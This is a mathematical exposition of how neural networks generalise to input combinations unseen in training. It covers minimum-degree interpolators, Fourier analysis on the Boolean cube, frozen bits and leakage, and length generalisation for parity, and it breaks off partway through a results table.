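| x1 and x2 are never both -1 | (1 - x1)(1 - x2) | x1x2 = x1 + x2 - 1 |
| x1x2x3 is always +1 | 1 - x1x2x3 | x1x2 = x3 |

If training includes only inputs with x1x2x3 = 1, where each bit is ±1, half of the cube is missing. This gap is easy to overlook in real data because each bit is still balanced and each pair of bits still takes all four combinations equally often. If the target is x1x2, the single bit x3 fits all the training data and is wrong at every unseen input.

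### Two bits with one combination missing

The smallest interesting case has the target x1x2, the exclusive-or of two bits, with the input (-1, -1) missing from training. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) uses the fact that (x1 - 1)(x2 - 1) is zero whenever either bit is +1. Multiplying this out gives x1x2 = x1 + x2 - 1 at the three seen inputs.

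| x1 | x2 | Seen in training | x1x2 | x1 + x2 - 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | -1 | yes | -1 | -1 |
| -1 | +1 | yes | -1 | -1 |
| -1 | -1 | no | 1 | -3 |

With one unseen input, there is one free number, c, and every interpolator has the form

x1x2 + c(1 - x1)(1 - x2) = c - c·x1 - c·x2 + (1 + c)·x1x2.

The interpolator equals 1 + 4c at (-1, -1). Setting c = -1 removes the product term and gives the only interpolator of degree 1. It equals -3 at (-1, -1), which has the same sign as OR. This polynomial corresponds to b1 + b2 in the earlier 0/1 example, which equals 2 at the missing input.

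Choosing the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared coefficients gives a different value, c = -1/4, because by Parseval's identity this interpolator equals 0 at the unseen input. Its squared error there is 1, compared with 16 for x1 + x2 - 1.

### Majority with one combination missing

Now let the target be the majority of three bits, and suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote -1. The polynomial (1 - x1)(1 - x2) is again zero on the seen domain. Multiplying it by x3/2 gives

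(x3 - x1x3 - x2x3 + x1x2x3)/2,

and adding this to (x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2 cancels the monomial of degree 3:

(x1 + x2 + 2x3 - x1x3 - x2x3)/2.

The new polynomial equals 1 when the first two voters both choose +1 and x3 when they disagree, which matches the majority in both cases. At the two unseen inputs the majority is -1, but the polynomial gives 1 at (-1, -1, +1) and -3 at (-1, -1, -1). Its sign is wrong at the first input and right at the second, and its squared error is 4 at both.

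Both examples remain in use as test problems for transformers, for instance in work by Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*.

### Why the degree alone is not enough

Several functions that fit the training data can share the lowest possible degree. Suppose the target is x1 + x2, and x1 and x2 are always equal in training. Then 2x1, 2x2 and x1 + x2 all fit, and all have degree 1. On the unseen inputs, where x1 = -x2, the target is 0, but 2x1 and 2x2 are 2 or -2.

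Abbe and colleagues therefore compare degree-profiles. A function's degree-profile lists its weight at each degree, from the highest degree down. Of two degree-profiles, the smaller is the one with the smaller entry at the first place where they differ. The minimum-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the smallest degree-profile.

In the example with equal bits, the interpolators of degree 1 are a·x1 + (2 - a)·x2 for any number a. Their weight at degree 1 is a² + (2 - a)², which is smallest at a = 1, so the minimum-degree interpolator is the target x1 + x2.

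Majority has the profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0), for degrees 3, 2, 1 and 0. The polynomial that replaces it when one combination is missing has the profile (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0). The second profile counts as smaller because its first entry is smaller, although the total weight has doubled from 1 to 2. Any reduction in weight at the highest degree takes priority over any increase at lower degrees. This is why the minimum-degree interpolator of a target with values ±1 can have values such as -3.

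### There is only one minimum-degree interpolator

Abbe and colleagues prove uniqueness by averaging. Suppose that two different interpolators, g and h, both have the smallest degree-profile. Their average, (g + h)/2, is also an interpolator, because g and h have the same values on the seen domain. If a monomial has coefficient a in g and b in h, its squared coefficient in the average is

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 - (a - b)²/4.

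We sum this over all monomials of one degree. Since g and h have equal weight at that degree, their average has the same weight minus a quarter of the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. At the highest degree where the coefficients of g and h differ, the average therefore has less weight than g and h, and above that degree it has the same weight. So the average has a smaller degree-profile than g and h, which contradicts the assumption that theirs is the smallest.

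Minimising the entries of the profile one at a time also finds the minimum-degree interpolator. The first step finds the interpolators with the least weight at degree n, the second keeps those with the least weight at degree n - 1, and so on down to degree 0. Each step is a least-squares problem.

The set of seen inputs limits the degree needed to fit any target. *Shattered Sets and the Hilbert Function* (2015) defines the interpolation degree of a set of inputs as the smallest d for which polynomials of degree at most d can match every possible labelling of the set. This degree is 1 for the three seen inputs of the two-bit example, and n - 1 when training covers the whole n-bit cube except one input. In the second case, the indicator polynomial of the missing input contains the monomial of all n bits, so adding the right multiple of it to the target removes that monomial without changing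 the target's value on any seen input.

Since most functions have degree n, leaving out a single input is usually enough to make the minimum-degree interpolator differ from the target.

### One frozen bit

In their earlier paper on Pointer Value Retrieval, Abbe and colleagues studied a simple kind of unseen domain, which they named the canonical holdout. One bit, say x1, is always +1 in training but takes both values at test time, so half of the cube is unseen.

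On the seen domain, x1 = 1, so x1·p equals p for any monomial p without x1. Replacing x1·p with p therefore preserves the fit and lowers that term's degree by one. The minimum-degree interpolator contains no x1, and we obtain it by setting x1 = 1 in the target's formula. For the target x1x2 + x1x3x4, this gives x2 + x3x4. The polynomial x1x2 + x3x4 also fits and also has degree 2, but its weight at degree 2 is 2 instead of 1.

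To compute the error, collect the monomials of the target that contain x1 and take x1 out of them:

f = A + x1·B,

where A and B are polynomials in the other bits. The minimum-degree interpolator is A + B everywhere. On the unseen half x1 is -1, so the target is A - B and the difference is 2B. The mean squared error there is the average of 4B², which by Parseval's identity is four times the sum of the squared coefficients of B. These are the coefficients of all monomials of f that contain x1, and the sum of their squares is the influence of x1. So

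mean squared error on the unseen half = 4 · Inf_1(f).

In the 2022 paper, the error equals the influence because the paper averages half the squared error over the whole cube, including the half seen in training, where the error is zero.

If the target takes only the values +1 and -1, so does the minimum-degree interpolator. Each wrong answer then has a squared error of 4, and the share of wrong answers on the unseen half equals the influence of the frozen bit. For example, if the target is the majority of three votes and voter 1 always votes +1 in training, the interpolator is the AND of the other two votes. When voter 1 votes -1, the correct result is their OR. AND and OR differ when the two votes differ, which is half of the time, matching each voter's influence of 1/2. In a parity that includes the frozen bit, that bit has influence 1, so the interpolator is wrong at every unseen input.

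Under squared error, a learner could do better on such targets by predicting 0 on the whole unseen half. The interpolator with the smallest sum of squared coefficients does this, so its mean squared error there is always 1 for a ±1 target. The minimum-degree interpolator has a lower error only if the influence of the frozen bit is below 1/4. Abbe and colleagues (2022) compare the two on a small Pointer Value Retrieval function, which returns x2x3 if x1 is +1 and x3x4 if x1 is -1. If x2 is frozen at +1, its influence is 1/2, so the minimum-degree interpolator has a mean squared error of 2 on the unseen half. Predicting 0 halves that error but doesn't indicate whether the correct value is +1 or -1.

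The same argument works for several frozen bits, and the minimum-degree interpolator sets all of them to +1. If the target is x1x2 and both bits are frozen, the interpolator is the constant 1, which is right at (-1, -1) but wrong at (+1, -1) and (-1, +1). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that the interpolator cannot match any target that depends on a frozen bit, and they prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for this setting.

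### One missing combination of k bits

The frozen bit and the two earlier examples are special cases of a more general one, in which a single combination of k bits never occurs in training. Say that x1, ..., xk are never all -1. The product

v = (1 - x1)(1 - x2) ... (1 - xk)

is zero on the seen domain and 2^k on the unseen domain. The first k bits are constant wherever v is not zero, so every interpolator has the form f + v · Q, where Q is a polynomial in the other n - k bits.

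Expanding v gives every product of the first k bits, each with coefficient +1 or -1. For each monomial p in the other bits, the coefficient of p in Q is free. Changing it changes the interpolator's coefficients on 2^k monomials, each the product of p and some selection of the first k bits. The largest of these is x1x2 ... xk · p. To get the smallest degree-profile, we start with the largest p and work down, each time choosing the coefficient of p in Q that makes the interpolator's coefficient on x1x2 ... xk · p zero. Abbe and colleagues (2024) prove the resulting rule, which is to replace the product x1x2 ... xk, wherever it occurs in the target, with the lower-degree polynomial that equals it on the seen domain.

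The coefficients of Q are therefore, apart from their signs, the coefficients of the target on the monomials that contain all k bits. Let W be the sum of the squares of these coefficients. The error at an unseen input is 2^k · Q, so by Parseval's identity

mean squared error on the unseen domain = 4^k · W.

For k = 1 this is the formula for the frozen bit. In the two-bit example, W is 1 and the error is 16. For majority, when two of the voters are never both -1 in training, W is 1/4 and the error is 4.

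The unseen share of the input space shrinks as k grows, but the error on it can grow as 2^k. If the target is the parity of the k bits, the minimum-degree interpolator's value at the missing combination is the correct answer multiplied by 1 - 2^k, so it always has the wrong sign. For ten bits, training covers 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, and at the last one the interpolator gives -1,023 instead of 1.

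### When the minimum-degree interpolator is the target

If no monomial of the target contains all k bits of the missing combination, W in the error formula is zero and the minimum-degree interpolator equals the target. The condition holds for every target of degree below k.

For a frozen bit, the condition is that the target does not depend on that bit. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. Let x = ±1 encode the animal, and let y be +1 if the pixel is red and −1 otherwise. Then x and xy fit the training data equally well, but they give opposite answers when y = −1. The target is x, which is also the minimum-degree interpolator.

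Aaronson and colleagues reach the same choice by preferring functions that depend on few features. They prove that, given enough examples, such a function that fits the training data also does well on test data if the features that it or the target uses have the same distribution in both. The guarantee does not cover xy, because xy uses the pixel.

A target can depend on every bit of the missing combination and still be its own minimum-degree interpolator. The switch function from earlier,

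f = (x1x3 + x2x3 + x1x4 - x2x4)/2,

is an example. Suppose that x1 and x2 are never both -1 in training. The switch function depends on both bits, but none of its monomials contains x1x2, so the minimum-degree interpolator is right on the whole unseen quarter of the cube. Choosing the lowest degree would not be enough here, because adding any multiple of (1 - x1)(1 - x2) gives another interpolator of degree 2. The degree-profile rules these out, since each adds weight at degree 2.

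The result depends on which combination is missing. If x1 and x3 are never both -1 in training, the monomial x1x3 gives W = 1/4 and a mean squared error of 4. The correct answer is 1 on three quarters of the unseen inputs and -1 on the rest, but the minimum-degree interpolator is negative on all of them.

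## Which of the fitting functions does a trained network choose?

A neural network that fits the whole seen domain has learned one of the interpolators, but the training data don't determine which one. Its answers on unseen inputs depend on the architecture and the training process. In their study of Pointer Value Retrieval, Abbe and colleagues (2022) conjectured that gradient descent leads several common architectures to the low-degree interpolator. They tested this with frozen bits, for which the conjecture predicts a specific error.

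### Freezing one bit at a time

In the main experiment the input had 11 bits. The first three, the pointer, selected where a three-bit window started among the other eight, the data bits. The label was the majority of the bits in the window, with a tie counted as 0. Windows that started near the end of the string had only one or two bits. For each data bit in turn, the researchers froze that bit at +1, trained a network until it fitted the remaining inputs, and measured half the squared error over the whole cube. If the network learns the minimum-degree interpolator, this error equals the influence of the frozen bit. The influences run from 0.06 for the first data bit, which lies in only one window, to 0.22 for the last.

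The experiments compared an MLP with four hidden layers, a transformer with 12 layers, and an MLP-Mixer, which is built like a transformer but uses small MLPs instead of attention to combine information from different positions. Averaged over 40 runs, the errors of the MLP and the transformer were close to the influence at every position. The Mixer's errors rose and fell with the influence but were higher.

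A larger version had 4 pointer bits and 16 data bits, with windows that wrapped around at the end. Each data bit then lies in w of the 16 windows of length w, so its influence is the total influence of the window's rule divided by 16. These are the errors, averaged over 20 runs:

| Rule for the window | Window length | Influence | MLP | Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
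| Parity | 3 | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.329 |
| Majority | 3 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.194 |
| Majority | 4 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.094 |

The MLP and the transformer stay within about 10 per cent of the influence, while the Mixer's error is about twice as large.

To find the source of the extra error, Abbe and colleagues tracked the network's Fourier coefficients during training. With x6 frozen at +1, for example, the constant 1 and the monomial x6 are the same function on the training data. The MLP and the transformer learned the constant, while the Mixer learned both to the same extent. In each such pair, the MLP and the transformer learned the lower-degree monomial first. Once that monomial fits the data, no error remains to increase the coefficient of the other. The researchers relate this to the way some networks learn a function's monomials in order of increasing degree.

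The share that a network puts on the larger monomials is its leakage. Leakage can move the error in either direction. Write the target as A + x1·B, with x1 frozen, and suppose that a network puts a share α of every monomial it learns on the version that contains x1. On the unseen half it then outputs (1 - 2α)(A + B), where the correct value is A - B. For a target with values ±1, A and B are uncorrelated, and their weights are 1 - I and I, where I is the influence of x1. The error in the 2022 measure is therefore

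(1 - α)² · I + α² · (1 - I).

Leakage below 2I makes the error smaller than the influence I. Leakage above 2I makes the error larger than I, because leakage also shrinks the A part of the output, which the minimum-degree interpolator gets right. For the majority of three, where I is 0.094, a leakage of 0.42 would produce the Mixer's error of 0.194. On parity, the Mixer's error was higher than the 0.25 that a network would get by outputting 0 on the whole unseen half.

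The networks' errors did not always match the influence this closely. On the 14-bit staircase x1 + x1x2 + ... + x1x2...x14, the MLP's error stayed very close to the influence, while the transformer and the Mixer had higher errors that followed the same trend. On x1x2 + 2x2x3 + ... + 10x10x11, only the Mixer's error did not match the influence closely. Changing the optimiser made less difference than changing the target. With Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent, even the Mixer's error matched the influence closely on 11-bit retrieval tasks with various window lengths, although the MLP and the Mixer did not fully learn the training data when the rule was a parity of four bits.

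### The random-features theorem

These experiments show a tendency without explaining it. Abbe and colleagues (2024) proved that random features models have the same tendency, in a paper that extends their 2023 work on the unseen domain. With N neurons, the model's output is

(1/√N) · (a_1·φ_1(x) + ... + a_N·φ_N(x)),

where φ_i(x) is the output of neuron i and a_i is its trainable output weight. The weights and the bias inside each neuron are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/n.

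The proof starts with the Fourier expansion of a single neuron. Since the weights on all input bits have the same distribution, the neuron's squared coefficient has the same average on every monomial of j bits. By Parseval's identity, all its squared coefficients add up to the average of φ², which does not grow with n. There are about n^j/j! monomials of j bits, so the average squared coefficient on each is at most of order 1/n^j. A condition on the activation function ensures that it is not much smaller. A random neuron on 100 bits thus has squared coefficients of order 1/100 on single bits and 1/1,000,000 on products of three bits.

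The neuron's coefficients on two different monomials are also uncorrelated. Some bit belongs to only one of the two monomials. Flipping the sign of the neuron's weight on that bit flips the sign of that monomial's coefficient and leaves the other coefficient unchanged. Since the weight is equally likely to have either sign, the product of the two coefficients averages to zero.

Together these facts give a price for each monomial. To produce the monomial χ_S with coefficient 1, the cheapest choice is to make each output weight proportional to that neuron's coefficient on S. Let c_j be the average squared coefficient on a monomial of j bits. With many neurons, the squared output weights then add up to 1/c_j, and the contributions to every other monomial cancel. So an interpolator g costs

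sum of ĝ(S)² / c_|S| over all sets S,

which is roughly its weight at degree 0, plus n times its weight at degree 1, plus n² times its weight at degree 2, and so on.

If the output weights start at zero, every step of gradient descent adds to them a combination of the neurons' responses to the training inputs. Only one exact fit can result from such steps, and it is the one with the smallest sum of squared output weights, even though the training loss does not penalise that sum. For large n, one unit of Fourier weight at a high degree adds far more to the sum than any fixed amount at lower degrees. The resulting fit is therefore the minimum-degree interpolator, which has the least Fourier weight at the highest degree, then at the next, and so on.

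An interpolator could also use irrelevant bits, but averaging it over all settings of those bits removes every monomial that contains one of them. The average still fits the training data, because whether an input is unseen depends only on the relevant bits. It also has a lower value of the quantity being minimised.

### How fast the leakage disappears

By the theorem, the difference between the learned function and the minimum-degree interpolator tends to zero as n grows. Pushkin and colleagues, who study inputs that are not bits, bound the learned function's weight at each degree. Let p be the lowest degree of any interpolator, and let ε be the factor by which the squared coefficients shrink per degree (1/n for bits). Some interpolator of degree p has a squared norm of at most a constant times 1/ε^p, and the learned function's squared norm is no larger, because it is the interpolator with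 the smallest norm. Each unit of weight at degree j adds at least a constant times 1/ε^j to the squared norm, so the learned function has weight at most a constant times ε^(j-p) at degree j.

The size of the leakage can be worked out for a small case. Suppose that the target is x1x2, x1 is frozen, and c_j is exactly 1/n^j. The interpolators that use only these two bits are

(1 - α)·x2 + α·x1x2,

which cost (1 - α)²·n + α²·n². The minimum is at α = 1/(n + 1), or 6 per cent for 15 bits and 1 per cent for 100. If the target is instead the parity of k bits and the combination with all of them equal to -1 is missing, the same calculation gives

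α = 1 - (n/(n + 1))^k.

For k = 2 this is 12 per cent on 15 bits and 5 per cent on 40. For k = n it is more than half and tends to about 63 per cent as n grows. The minimum-degree interpolator then uses 2^n - 1 smaller monomials, whose total penalty is larger than that of the single large one. The theorem therefore requires a sparse function, one whose number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows.

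### The activation function matters

The lower bound on the neuron's coefficients holds for any continuous activation function that grows no faster than a polynomial, provided that its first Hermite coefficients, as many as there are relevant bits, are non-zero. Hermite coefficients are the weights in the function's expansion over a standard family of polynomials for Gaussian variables. The function (1 + z)^6 meets these conditions for up to six relevant bits.

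The square function z² gives single bits no advantage over pairs, because its average squared coefficients on both shrink as 1/n².

ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, is the important exception, since it is the usual choice in practice. Its Hermite coefficients of odd order are zero from order 3 on. An odd monomial of three or more bits therefore costs about as much as one with an extra bit. To show the effect, Abbe and colleagues trained random features models on

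x1x2x3 + x1x4x5x6

with x1 frozen at +1, so that the minimum-degree interpolator is x2x3 + x4x5x6. With the activation (1 + z)^6, the model learned that function. With ReLU it replaced x1x2x3 by x2x3, as before, but gave x4x5x6 and x1x4x5x6 the same coefficient. In ReLU models the pull towards low degree is thus missing between sizes 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on.

### Linear networks

In a random features model, the first layer never changes. To study a network in which every weight changes, Abbe and colleagues used linear networks, which have no activation functions. The output is always a linear function of the bits. If x1 is always +1 in training, the x1 term and the constant term are interchangeable on the training data, so the only open question is how training splits their combined coefficient between them. The minimum-degree interpolator puts all of it on the constant.

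Ordinary linear regression does not learn the minimum-degree interpolator. The frozen bit's weight and the constant receive the same gradient at every step, so if both start near zero, each ends up with half of their total. For the target 1 + 2x1, both end at 1.5, and the learned function is 0 at x1 = -1, where the correct value is -1 and the minimum-degree interpolator gives 3. The 2022 study proved this and showed that the resulting error is a quarter of the squared difference between the two true coefficients. The error equals the influence only if the frozen function averages to zero.

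Depth changes the outcome. In a diagonal network, each bit's coefficient is a product of L weights, one per layer, while the constant is a single number. The weights and the constant all start close to zero. The constant changes at a rate that depends only on the remaining error. The gradient on each of the frozen bit's weights is also multiplied by the product of that bit's other weights, so it is tiny at first. As a result, the constant accounts for nearly the whole sum before the frozen bit's weights have grown.

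With two layers, the equations can be solved. If the two true coefficients add up to 1 and both weights of the frozen bit start at 0.1, the bit ends with a coefficient of about 0.065. If both weights start at 0.01, the coefficient ends at about 0.0007. Abbe and colleagues (2024) proved that, for every depth of two or more, the frozen bit's coefficient falls below any chosen level if the starting weights are small enough. The theorem applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

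Their second theorem covers a two-layer network in which every input feeds every neuron. The frozen bit's weights receive the same gradient as the first layer's biases, and the proof shows that the last layer's bias learns the constant before either can grow. The proof requires the last layer's initial weights to have a larger sum of squares than the first layer's.

For deeper fully connected networks, the claim is a conjecture. In an experiment with four layers of 256 neurons and 13 input bits, the contribution of the first three layers' biases went to zero as the researchers shrank the starting weights. In the 2022 experiments, too, the error of linear networks moved from the value given by the regression formula towards the influence as the networks became deeper or their starting weights became smaller.

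### Reading a network's coefficients

None of these theorems covers a transformer, so for transformers the evidence is experimental. The experiments rely on the fact that a network with n inputs and one real output is itself a function on the cube, so its Fourier coefficients follow from the usual formula, with the averages taken over all inputs, seen and unseen. Abbe and colleagues chose n = 15 because a computer can still list all 32,768 inputs, which leaves no sampling error in either the training data or the coefficients. They trained on every seen input and repeated each experiment ten times. The targets were these:

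| Target | Missing from training | Seen inputs | Minimum-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 - 1.25·x2x3 + 1.5·x3x1 | x1x2x3 = -1 | 16,384 | x3 - 1.25·x1 + 1.5·x2 |
| x1x2 | x1 = x2 = -1 | 24,576 | x1 + x2 - 1 |
| x1x2x3 + x2x3x4 + ... + x15x1x2 | x1 = x2 = x3 = -1 | 28,672 | the same sum, with x1x2x3 replaced by x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x1 - x1 - x2 - x3 + 1 |

The third target tests whether the network tends towards symmetric functions. Moving every bit one place along the string, and the last bit to the front, does not change the target but does change the minimum-degree interpolator, so a network that tended towards functions with this symmetry would recover the target. The target also uses all 15 bits, a case the random-features theorem does not cover.

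The transformer was a 12-layer encoder, in which each position attends to all the others. The random features model had 8,192 ReLU neurons. On all three targets, both models learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. The learned coefficients were close to zero on all three product terms for the first target, on x1x2 for the second, and on x1x2x3 for the third.

The transformer's error on the third target is a separate check. The target's coefficient on x1x2x3 is 1, so the minimum-degree interpolator has a mean squared error of 64 on the unseen eighth of the cube, or 8 averaged over the whole cube. The transformer's error was 8.14, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across runs.

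The researchers also tried 40 input bits. Listing all inputs is impossible at that size, so they sampled 32,768 for training and the same number to estimate the coefficients. Each estimated coefficient has an uncertainty of about 0.006 for a function with values around 1. The random features model leaked less on x1x2 than it had on 15 bits, as the theorem predicts. The other networks leaked as much as before. Abbe and colleagues expected this, because networks that adjust their first layer can find the relevant bits, after which the number of irrelevant bits matters little. When the target was the majority of three bits and the training inputs never had bits 1 and 2 both equal to -1, the random features model learned the minimum-degree interpolator and the transformer came close. No network recovered the majority function, although that function treats the three bits alike and the interpolator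 does not.

### MLPs, mean-field networks and the learning rate

Two other architectures leaked more, learning mixtures in which the higher-degree monomials kept a visible share on the three 15-bit targets. One was an MLP with four hidden layers of the same sizes as in the 2022 study, and the other was a two-layer network with 65,536 neurons in the mean-field scaling. This scaling divides the summed output by the number of neurons instead of its square root. The first-layer weights must then move a long way before the output changes much, so the network learns new features instead of recombining random ones.

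The learning rate affects the size of that share. When an MLP was trained on x1x2 with one combination missing, larger learning rates gave more leakage, until training became unstable at a learning rate of about 0.2. The leakage always stayed below one half, which was too little to give the correct sign at the missing input. The correct value there is 1, and a mixture with leakage α equals 4α - 3, which is positive only if α exceeds 3/4.

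Nobody has explained why larger steps increase the leakage. The proofs for linear networks assume infinitely small steps, and the proof for random features describes where training ends up, not the path it takes, so neither accounts for the effect of step size.

### When nearly every bit matters

Abbe and colleagues (2024) then varied the total number of bits, n, while keeping the target the same. For the parity of two bits with one combination missing, the random features model leaked heavily when n was very small and less as n grew, while the transformer stayed near the minimum-degree interpolator throughout.

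For the parity of four bits with one of them frozen, the transformer learned almost exactly the true parity, including its values on the unseen half, when the input consisted of those four bits only. When the input also included a few irrelevant bits, the coefficient on the four-bit product fell rapidly and the network learned the three-bit product instead.

The random-features formula does not predict this, since it gives a leakage of only 20 per cent for a frozen bit among four. The paper suggests that other tendencies, specific to each architecture, may dominate when there are no irrelevant bits. It cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which transformers learned the AND of all their input bits and did not end at the minimum-degree interpolator, and it treats such cases as a boundary effect. Most networks in practice receive many irrelevant inputs, which supports that view, but a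 small logical task whose only inputs are the relevant variables is one of these boundary cases.

### Attention that only looks back

Language models usually use causal attention, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. To encode order, many also add position embeddings, which are vectors that mark each place in the string, although causal attention alone lets a network recover some information about position.

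Abbe and colleagues tested causal attention with 16 input bits and the parity of two of them, one of which was frozen at +1. The original transformer treats all positions alike, and its leakage was negligible wherever the two bits stood. With causal attention, the position mattered. The leakage is the average of ten runs:

| Target | Frozen bit | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
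|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 | x1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x1x2 | x2 | -0.02 | 0.02 |
| x15x16 | x15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x15x16 | x16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| x3x9 | x3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| x3x9 | x9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| x8x14 | x8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x8x14 | x14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The two large values occur when the frozen bit is the first or last in the string, but even there the network did not learn the true parity. On the unseen half, a mixture with leakage α equals the free bit multiplied by 1 - 2α, where the correct factor is -1. Leakages of 0.55 and 0.47 give factors of -0.10 and 0.06, so both networks output values close to zero. Their mean squared errors on that half are about 0.8 and 1.1, far below the minimum-degree interpolator's 4, but only the network with leakage 0.55 gets the sign right.

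Position embeddings removed most of the leakage, though 0.17 remained when the first bit was frozen. The paper does not explain the pattern and leaves causal attention to later research. Its tasks also differ from language modelling because the network outputs one number for a fixed-length string, so the table gives little evidence of how a large language model treats missing combinations.

### What later studies add

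*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes the evidence for the minimum-degree hypothesis in transformers as limited to experiments and to much simpler architectures. It adds a theorem that functions with few non-zero coefficients, mostly on small monomials, can be written as transformers of low sharpness, and that this guarantees good generalisation. Low sharpness means that small changes to the weights barely raise the training error. The theorem concerns an idealised learner that finds such a solution, and does not establish whether gradient descent finds one.

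*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) cites this tendency as an earlier finding and asks whether a preference for simple functions could lead a network to recover the hidden variables that generated its data. The paper's minimum-degree solutions are all the solutions of lowest degree, so there can be several.

A closer look at the transformer comes from Ma and colleagues, who reran the 15-bit tasks with a modified version of the original code. Their standard transformer had 4 layers instead of 12, and they averaged over five runs. On x1x2, it classified every seen input correctly and the missing combination wrongly in every run, which agrees with the sign of the minimum-degree interpolator. The size of the errors does not agree so well:

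| Target | Error measured over | Minimum-degree interpolator | Transformer | Leakage that would give this error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 | whole cube | 4 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Majority of three | whole cube | 1 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Three weighted products | unseen half | 19.25 | 14.98 | 0.12 |

The last column assumes that the network learned a mixture of the target and the minimum-degree interpolator. On the sum of 15 products, the network got only 94 per cent of the seen inputs right, so its error there has other sources too. Leakage of 0.4 is far from the near-zero coefficients in the original experiments. Ma and colleagues did not look for the cause. Their network was smaller, and its learning rate started at 0.001, which is high for training a transformer with Adam. Larger steps increased leakage in MLPs, so the learning rate is a plausible cause.

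In the majority task, accuracy on unseen inputs can depend heavily on the exact amount of leakage. A mixture with leakage α is always right when all three voters choose -1, but is right at (-1, -1, +1) only if α exceeds one half. Its accuracy on the unseen domain is therefore either 50 or 100 per cent. Ma and colleagues report an average of 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 22 points, which is what four runs at 50 per cent and one at 100 would give. If so, one network in five learned to answer as the true majority does, after the same training on the same data as the other four.

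## Why do networks trained on short inputs go wrong on long ones?

Networks that fit a rule perfectly on short inputs often fail to apply it to longer ones. Researchers call the ability to handle longer inputs length generalisation, and parity is a standard example of a task where networks lack it. Abbe and colleagues (2024) treat the failure as a case of generalisation on the unseen, where the short inputs are the seen domain and the network learns an interpolator that is wrong on the long ones.

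Length can mean the number of bits, so that test strings have more bits than training strings, or the number of -1s, so that all strings have n bits but training includes only those with at most r bits equal to -1. A parity is a product of bits, and a +1 leaves a product unchanged, so a string with few -1s acts like a short input padded with blanks. Anil and colleagues showed in 2022, with fine-tuned language models, that both versions capture the difficulty of generalising to longer inputs. Abbe and colleagues study the second version, in which the cube stays the same size and the minimum-degree interpolator is easy to work out.

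### Short strings determine every low-degree polynomial

For any target f, exactly one polynomial of degree at most r agrees with f on every string with at most r bits equal to -1.

To show that there is at least one, we take any r + 1 bits. They are never all -1 on a short string, so their product equals a polynomial of degree r on short strings, as with the missing combinations in the earlier examples. Every monomial with more than r bits contains such a product, so we can replace the monomial with smaller ones, and repeat until none has more than r bits.

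Only one polynomial of degree at most r matches the target on every short string. Each short string corresponds to a set of at most r positions that hold -1, and each monomial of degree at most r corresponds to a set of at most r bits, so there is the same number, D, of each. Fitting the target therefore means solving D linear equations in D unknown coefficients. We have just shown that these equations have a solution whatever the target's values are, and a square linear system that always has a solution has only one.

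All other interpolators have degree above r, so this polynomial is the minimum-degree interpolator. If the target has degree at most r, it is this polynomial, and a learner that picks the minimum-degree interpolator extrapolates perfectly. For example, if the target is the majority of three bits out of 100, the 166,751 strings with at most three -1s determine it on all 2^100 inputs. If the target's degree is above r, the interpolator differs from it on some longer string. The training length such a learner needs is therefore the target's degree.

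### Parity on longer strings

For the parity of three bits with r = 1, training covers four strings, and the only polynomial of degree 1 that fits them is x1 + x2 + x3 - 2.

| Bits equal to -1 | Number of strings | Seen in training | Parity | x1 + x2 + x3 - 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | yes | -1 | -1 |
| 2 | 3 | no | 1 | -3 |
| 3 | 1 | no | -1 | -5 |

The fit is off by 4 at each of the four unseen strings, so its mean squared error is 16 on the unseen half and 8 over the whole cube.

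The same pattern holds for the parity of k bits. Let s be the number of these bits that equal -1. A product of i factors of the form (x_j - 1) equals (-2)^i if all i bits are -1 and 0 otherwise. Adding up all such products therefore gives (-2)^i times the number of ways to choose i of the s bits, written binomial(s, i). By the binomial theorem,

parity = (1 - 2)^s = 1 - 2s + 4 · binomial(s, 2) - 8 · binomial(s, 3) + ...

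If s is at most r, every term after the one with binomial(s, r) is zero. Dropping those terms leaves a polynomial of degree r that is correct on all the short strings, so it is the minimum-degree interpolator. For r = 1 it is 1 - 2s, which is the fit in the table.

At s = r + 1, the first omitted term makes the fit wrong by 2^(r+1), and the errors grow quickly from there. The fit is a polynomial of degree r in s, and it changes sign r times between s = 0 and s = r, so all its zeros lie in that range. On every longer string, it therefore has the sign that the parity has at length r. A classifier that uses this sign is wrong at length r + 1, right at r + 2, wrong at r + 3, and so on.

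Abbe and colleagues bound the error from below using only the constant term. A product of i factors (x_j - 1) has constant term (-1)^i, and there are binomial(k, i) such products, so the fit's constant term is

1 - k + binomial(k, 2) - ... ± binomial(k, r) = ± binomial(k - 1, r).

The parity itself has no constant term, so by Parseval's identity the mean squared error over the cube is larger than binomial(k - 1, r)² when r is below k. For three bits and r = 1, this bound is 4, half the true error.

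To test the prediction, Abbe and colleagues trained an MLP on the parity of all 15 input bits, with r set to 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 15. The last two columns below follow from the counts and the bound.

| r | Share of the cube seen in training | Lower bound on the interpolator's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 9.0 million |
| 7 | 50% | 11.8 million |
| 8 | 70% | 9.0 million |
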